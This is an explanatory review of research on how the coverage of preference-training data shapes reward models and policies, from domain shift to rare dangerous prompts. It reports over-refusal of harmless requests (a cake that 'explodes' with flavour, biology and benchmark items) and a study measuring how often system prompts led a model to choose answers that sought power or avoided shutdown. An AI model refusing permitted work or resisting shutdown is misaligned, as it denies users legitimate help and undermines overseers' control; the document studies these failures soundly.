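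| Training data | Explicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 71.6 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 65.4 |

Explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on data similar to their training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was better in over 90% of the comparisons, usually by a few points. These datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling, so the results don't isolate the effect of new prompts. In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of annotators. The implicit model again did worse, as it did when the prompts stayed the same and only the responses changed.

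The implicit reward model's weakness carried over to the policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label the responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Developers who plan to use the implicit model to label responses to new kinds of prompt therefore have more reason to include those kinds in the original preference data.

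The accuracies of the Gemma-2B explicit reward model on individual datasets show how much $\tau$ can vary.

| Training data | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 67.4 | 63.9 | 70.4 |

On Chatbot Arena pairs, training on UltraFeedback worked about as well as training on Chatbot Arena itself ($\tau$ is about 1). When Chatbot Arena was used for training and UltraFeedback for testing, $\tau$ was only 0.59. UltraFeedback combines prompts from six sources, including shared ChatGPT conversations, so these results support the case for broad coverage over an exact match with deployment. But Lin and colleagues' version of UltraFeedback also has 340,000 pairs, compared with 22,000 from Chatbot Arena, and its size may have helped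 as much as its breadth.

Neither dataset prepared the model well for Anthropic's comparisons, where $\tau$ is 0.20 for Chatbot Arena and 0.39 for UltraFeedback. Anthropic's annotators judged some answers by how harmless they were and others by how helpful. More varied prompts wouldn't remove this loss if the labels still rewarded a different kind of answer.

### Policies trained on one domain

A policy has to write a good response, which is harder than recognising one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. They used three pairs of domains:

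- summaries of Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles
- answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, then answers from a cooking forum
- requests about cybercrime, then requests about violence and physical harm

For the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a reference response written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred Llama's summary. In the last two rows, a larger "teacher" model wrote the preferred summaries. In the other rows with preference training, people provided the preference labels.

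| Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Reddit | None | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit | DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit | GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Reddit and news | DPO on Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | DPO on the same summaries | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| Teacher's news summaries | DPO on the same summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 |

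Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the 31.8-point gap between the two domains after DPO on Reddit, and conclude that DPO and similar methods specialise too heavily in the training domain. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29.0 points. DPO on Reddit preferences raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit and by 22 on news, so much of the benefit carried over. However, on a log-odds scale, which allows for the difficulty of improving a win rate that is already high, the gain on news was only half the gain on Reddit.

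GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to each prompt, had a gap of only 3.8 points, which Karouzos and colleagues count in its favour. But the gap was small because GRPO did far worse than DPO on Reddit posts, while its win rate on news articles was almost the same as DPO's. The win rate on the kind of prompt left out of training is therefore more useful to a developer than the gap.

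Adding news articles with reference summaries to the supervised stage raised the win rate on news by 10 points and lowered it on Reddit by only 2, without any preference labels for news. Developers can therefore use example answers to cover a kind of prompt missing from the preference data, and these may be easier to obtain than comparisons. The supervised stage still needed Reddit data. When it used only news summaries and was followed by DPO on Reddit, the model won only 67.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 56.8% on news.

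The largest gains came from pseudo-labelling, in which Karouzos and colleagues built preference pairs for the new domain without human labels. They marked a teacher model's response as chosen and the dataset's original response as rejected. To separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the domain, they also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. DPO with the teacher's Reddit summaries improved on the untrained model by 75% as much as DPO with its news summaries, so $\tau$ was about 0.75. With supervised fine-tuning alone, $\tau$ was 0.42.

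They attribute the rest of the benefit to having data from the right domain. The Reddit scores count against this explanation, because training on news summaries also produced the better model on Reddit posts, with win rates of 95.8 to 90.5 with DPO and 95.7 to 72.4 with supervised fine-tuning alone. If the match between domains were the main cause, Reddit summaries should have worked best on Reddit posts. The teacher's news summaries may have been better examples, or they may have been longer, which could matter because the win rates aren't adjusted for length.

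The evaluation also favours pseudo-labelling. The training pairs teach the model to prefer the teacher's style to the human reference. The judge then compares the model's output with a human reference, so the high win rates partly measure how well the model has learned that preference.

Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries monotonous. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, and 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO and similar methods with pseudo-labels. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing began "The article discusses". A model's win rate on a new kind of prompt can therefore rise while its responses lose the variety that is useful for other prompts, such as requests for a story or a list of ideas.

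However, a small amount of data was enough. Cutting the synthetic news data by 90% lowered DPO's win rate on news from 78.5 to 77.1, and three other methods did slightly better with the smaller set. Including some prompts of a given kind may therefore bring most of the benefit, even if their share of the training data doesn't match their share of everyday use.

#### Cooking and safety

Moving from engineering to cooking questions seemed to reduce performance almost not at all. But the judge had only rated general helpfulness, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with a judge that penalised answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum. One question asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. A model trained on engineers' preferences explained how they absorb fat and keep the bird from burning, whereas the untrained model answered that they flavour the gravy.

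With the stricter judge, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering data fell from 61.5 to 57.6. Karouzos and colleagues see this as evidence of a style mismatch that the general judge missed. But the win rate of a model fine-tuned on cooking answers fell almost as much, from 64.9 to 61.5. Only the models trained on the teacher's answers, and one that combined both forums with DPO, did better under the stricter judge. The drop may therefore come more from the quality of the forum answers than from the missing cooking prompts.

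In the safety test, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged unsafe answers. Training Llama with GRPO and a reward model based on cybercrime preferences raised its share of safe answers from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. Training Llama instead on a teacher's responses to violence prompts gave a share of 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime, which this training left out.

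Llama learned little from the cybercrime preferences, but what it learned carried over to the kinds of prompt that training left out. It learned much more from the teacher, and that carried over too, so the missing domain wasn't the main obstacle. The original labels record which of two responses is safer, but both may be unsafe. The score also doesn't detect excessive refusal, because refusing any request counts as safe.

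### Adding data from Chatbot Arena

The experiments above leave out a kind of prompt and measure the drop in performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how Chatbot Arena ranks models, instead adds prompts from the source used for the test. It used supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, to train a 7-billion-parameter model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. The remaining examples covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

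The paper then measured the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share from Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Data that resemble the prompts a model will face can therefore be very valuable. Chatbot Arena's operators objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts scored by a language model, and doesn't represent the votes of people on the site. This is a fair objection to using the result to estimate gains on the leaderboard, but it matters less to whether training data should resemble the test.

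Most of the gain also came from the first portion of the Chatbot Arena data. Each run used about 166,000 examples. In the 30% mix, about 50,000 of these came from Chatbot Arena, and they raised the win rate by 19 points. Another 67,000 raised it by only 7 more. The first portion added over three times as much per example, although the second also displaced more of the other data. As with the reduced set of news summaries, including a kind of prompt seems to matter more than giving it a large share.

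The experiment gives weaker evidence about what Chatbot Arena data leave out. MMLU tests knowledge that the model mostly acquired in pretraining, so a steady score there doesn't show that the model kept its ability to answer unusual requests. The mixes presumably differed in response quality as well as in prompts, and the paper doesn't vary the two separately.

A developer who copied Chatbot Arena's mix of prompts would also inherit its quirks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that one release of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The mix also changes quickly. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A dataset that matched everyday use in 2023 would have had very little Russian by 2024 standards, while a broader one could have included more from the start.

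However, about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. On a leaderboard, this repetition gives an advantage to developers who have seen the previous month's prompts. In an ordinary service, it is a good reason to train on recent use, since users benefit from better answers to recurring questions.

### Training on raw user conversations

The most direct way to match everyday use is to train on users' conversations with the model. These contain no preference labels, but users often reveal what was wrong with an answer in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses these messages without turning them into preference pairs. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. Given both the original question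 and the complaint, the model becomes less likely to write "water is wet".

The method measures this change for every token $y_i$ of the original response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability that the model gives to $y_i$ at that point in the response, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability it gives when it can also see the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If the next message is on a new subject, $A_i$ is usually close to zero, so the model learns little from it.

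Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, instructions that code can check | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
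| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The random conversations slightly improved general scores and lowered the score for mathematics and coding by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Both changes would be expected from copying everyday use, since mathematics and coding are a small part of WildChat. But the WildFeedback conversations come from the same log and raised that score by 1.5 points, so unhelpful follow-up messages may explain the loss better than the mix of subjects does.

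The smaller Qwen3-4B showed a clearer trade-off. Training on WildFeedback raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, a general benchmark, from 37.9 to 46.1 but lowered its score for mathematics and coding from 9.0 to 7.8.

Real prompts also don't help if the answers paired with them are poor. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged ChatGPT answers, its AlpacaEval 2 score halved to 18.9, and its score for mathematics and coding fell to 3.1. They report substantial declines on every benchmark, including creative writing, even though writing is by far the most common use in WildChat. Some of the logged answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

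Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, built preference pairs from WildChat. When a user asked for a correction, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its answer using that message, and the rewrite became the chosen response. Training on all these pairs with DPO improved the model by only 2.5 points in a test based on real users and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. They then dropped rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and applied the RIP filter. With the filtered pairs, they report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points.

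These results suggest that the quality of prompts matters more than exactly matching everyday use. But the filter may have narrowed coverage, since RIP tends to remove prompts that call for short replies or that models refuse. Jin and colleagues' average scores can't show whether performance on such prompts suffered.

They also tested breadth directly by comparing data from 1,268 users with an equally large set from ten. The model trained on the larger group's data did better with held-out WildChat users. Ten people provide a limited range of subjects and reactions, so the result supports capping the data from any one user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It doesn't show whether variety in subjects or in reactions matters more.

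In another experiment, Jin and colleagues found strong transfer between subjects. They simulated conversations in which a user pointed out a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it, and trained the model to prefer its revised solution. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 25.4% on Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, and from 14.5% to 18.4% on competition problems. It rose even more, from 26.3% to 33.1%, on GPQA, which asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, although training had included no conversations about those sciences. The model may have learned to reason more carefully, which helps in many subjects. Training on mathematics is much less likely to teach it which answers about Australian visas are correct.

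## Rare prompts with serious consequences

A prompt's share of everyday use determines how often a model can fail on it, but not how much harm each failure does. The expected number of failures on a kind of prompt is

$$N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of queries, $p$ is the kind's share of them and $f$ is the chance of a bad answer. Suppose a service answers a billion queries, one in a million is of a dangerous kind, and the model answers one in ten of those badly. That makes 100 failures. A common kind with 30% of the queries and a failure rate of 1% produces 3 million. The rare kind still does more harm in total if each of its failures is more than 30,000 times as harmful.

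Preference data that matched deployment proportions would miss such prompts. A dataset the size of UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 prompts, would contain 0.06 of them on average. If a failure on one of them did 10,000 times the usual harm, the cost-weighted rule for splitting a labelling budget would give them about 9% of the labels.

Tests before release can also miss rare, dangerous prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million queries. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of containing none, but a deployment of ten billion queries would contain about a hundred.

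### Repeated sampling

The failure rate $f$ is hard to measure because a model's answer depends partly on chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they generated one response by choosing the most probable word at every step, then 10,000 more by random sampling. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

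| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

A language model judged the responses, and with 10,000 attempts per request, even rare misjudgements can affect the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

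The chance of a harmful response also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, much as different users might. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful response rose from under one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A safe answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings safely, and one preference pair may not be enough to cover a dangerous request.

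### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the worst cases in a much larger deployment. They start with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows a given behaviour:

$$f(x) = P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[B(y) = 1\big]$$

Here $B(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x)$ measures how close prompt $x$ comes to causing a failure, which a single response can't show.

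Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log f)$, which rises with $f$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

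with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks $-\log Q(n)$ by a constant factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$, then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases take it to 4.5 and then 3.4, so one prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 1 in 2,400.

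The main experiments covered requests for information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond to a given request with one specific harmful text. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

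The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This difference is important because a low forecast falsely reassures developers.

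Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers every request once. Even if each of 500,000 requests has only a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

The probability that a model produces one specific text understates the risk, because the model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated the information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

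The method also worked for behaviour no user had asked for. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for uses such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues measured how often each one led Claude to choose multiple-choice answers that sought power, avoided shutdown or moved its weights elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 on questions where no system prompt in the test had exceeded 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

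### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

These forecasts span up to three orders of magnitude, but they assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets. For real deployments, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model.

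Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can fail even without a prompt shift. In one of their tests, a model has to keep a password secret, and the most dangerous prompts make up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while 891 deployment prompts contain about three. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the milder prompts, so the forecast is too low.

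The forecast is less accurate when the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

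They also tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 63, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues may have got better results because they used requests that one model wrote about one substance, which probably vary less than real users' prompts.

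Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they split their 7,725 rewordings at random. Nearly every original request therefore had rewordings in both the test and deployment sets, so the result doesn't show that the forecast works for new kinds of request.

### Sensitive requests in training data

Developers collect dangerous prompts deliberately because a random sample of everyday prompts would contain too few of them. A dataset built only for safety training can consist entirely of sensitive requests. In WildChat, by comparison, about 6% of messages were flagged, and many of those were probably offensive rather than dangerous.

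Too much safety data leads to over-refusal, when a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused it, but complied when they changed those words to "bold" and "burst". They conclude that the model reacts to alarming words and neglects the context.

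They then fine-tuned this model on TRIDENT-Core, a safety dataset, with and without 3,000 harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused, counting a response as a refusal if it began with a typical refusal phrase. HarmBench and JailbreakV contain harmful requests, and XSTest and SGTest contain harmless ones that look harmful.

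| Further training | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 53 | 11 | 14 |
| Safety data, supervised | 100 | 81 | 47 | 45 |
| Safety data and lookalikes, supervised | 96 | 74 | 6 | 8 |
| Safety data and lookalikes, DPO | 89 | 66 | 2 | 1 |

Safety data alone made the model refuse more harmful requests, but it also more than tripled refusals of harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones removed this side effect and kept most of the gain on JailbreakV. DPO nearly eliminated over-refusal but reduced safety somewhat. Part of that reduction may come from how refusals were counted, since a GPT-4o judge would catch refusals in less typical wording. The DPO model refused 95% of HarmBench requests according to a GPT classifier.

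Lookalikes from three other sources brought XSTest refusals down to 9–10%, so most of the benefit came from including this kind of prompt at all. Wu and colleagues had studied XSTest when designing their lookalikes, so SGTest is the fairer comparison. Refusals on SGTest were 10–14% with lookalikes from the other sources and 8% with theirs.

### Over-refusal in recent models

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same protein-design task with a harmless target, a riskier one and a tightly regulated one. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

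A model with a high refusal rate couldn't necessarily tell these targets apart. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on regulated ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, so it refused at most 21% of the prompts about harmless targets. Six models refused more often overall. The prompts about regulated targets also described legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right.

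Other recent tests found frequent refusals in specialised work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of 100 harmless examples and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of items. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the coding items but only 3% of the game items.

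Preference training may have little to do with many of these refusals. *GlobeBench* attributes the cybersecurity blocks to separate classifiers that stop certain requests. Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude refusals in their test mainly to Anthropic's service, not to the models' weights, because almost all the refusals had the same stated reason. This may explain why Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the *GlobeBench* items even though Anthropic reports that the model has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Changing the preference data wouldn't remove refusals that come from a separate classifier.

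Trained models still show a trade-off between avoiding needless refusals and refusing harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### General mix, separate set or separate stage

The simplest option is to add sensitive prompts to the general mix. Training on them alongside ordinary requests should make the model less likely to learn to refuse every prompt that contains an alarming word. Wu and colleagues' results support mixing harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, but they didn't test a mix with everyday prompts.

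Automatic filters and weights can undo the deliberate over-representation of rare prompts in a general mix. The RIP filter, for example, removed every unsafe prompt. Importance weighting would have a similar effect. If one-in-a-million prompts made up 5% of the training pairs, their weight would be 0.00002. Multiplying that by a harm factor of 10,000 would raise it to 0.2.

A separate set lets developers exempt these prompts from such rules and give annotators different instructions. Training on general labels may not teach a model the right standard for harmlessness, as the poor transfer to Anthropic's comparisons suggested. The right response to the same prompt can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. Preference data for this behaviour would need to record the user's status.

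A separate set doesn't require a separate training stage. A later stage lets developers correct dangerous behaviour without repeating the whole of preference training, but it can also change behaviour on ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues' experiment was a later stage, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had safety training. Using only safety data in that stage caused the sharp rise in over-refusal.

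In a separate stage, Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models so that forecasts of the models' worst failures would be more accurate. In the password test, this lowered the highest chance of a leak about as much as training directly against leaks did. A penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts limited side effects. But in their first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, they applied the penalty at the wrong point in the response, and both training methods made the model's replies collapse. After they moved the penalty to the start of the reply and used a gentler version of their method, the models answered normally.

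These experiments support including harmless lookalikes and checking performance on everyday prompts, but they don't establish whether sensitive prompts should be mixed with everyday ones or saved for a final training stage. A direct comparison would train the same model both ways, using the same harmful requests, lookalikes and everyday prompts, and measure each version's harmful answers, over-refusal and performance on everyday prompts.
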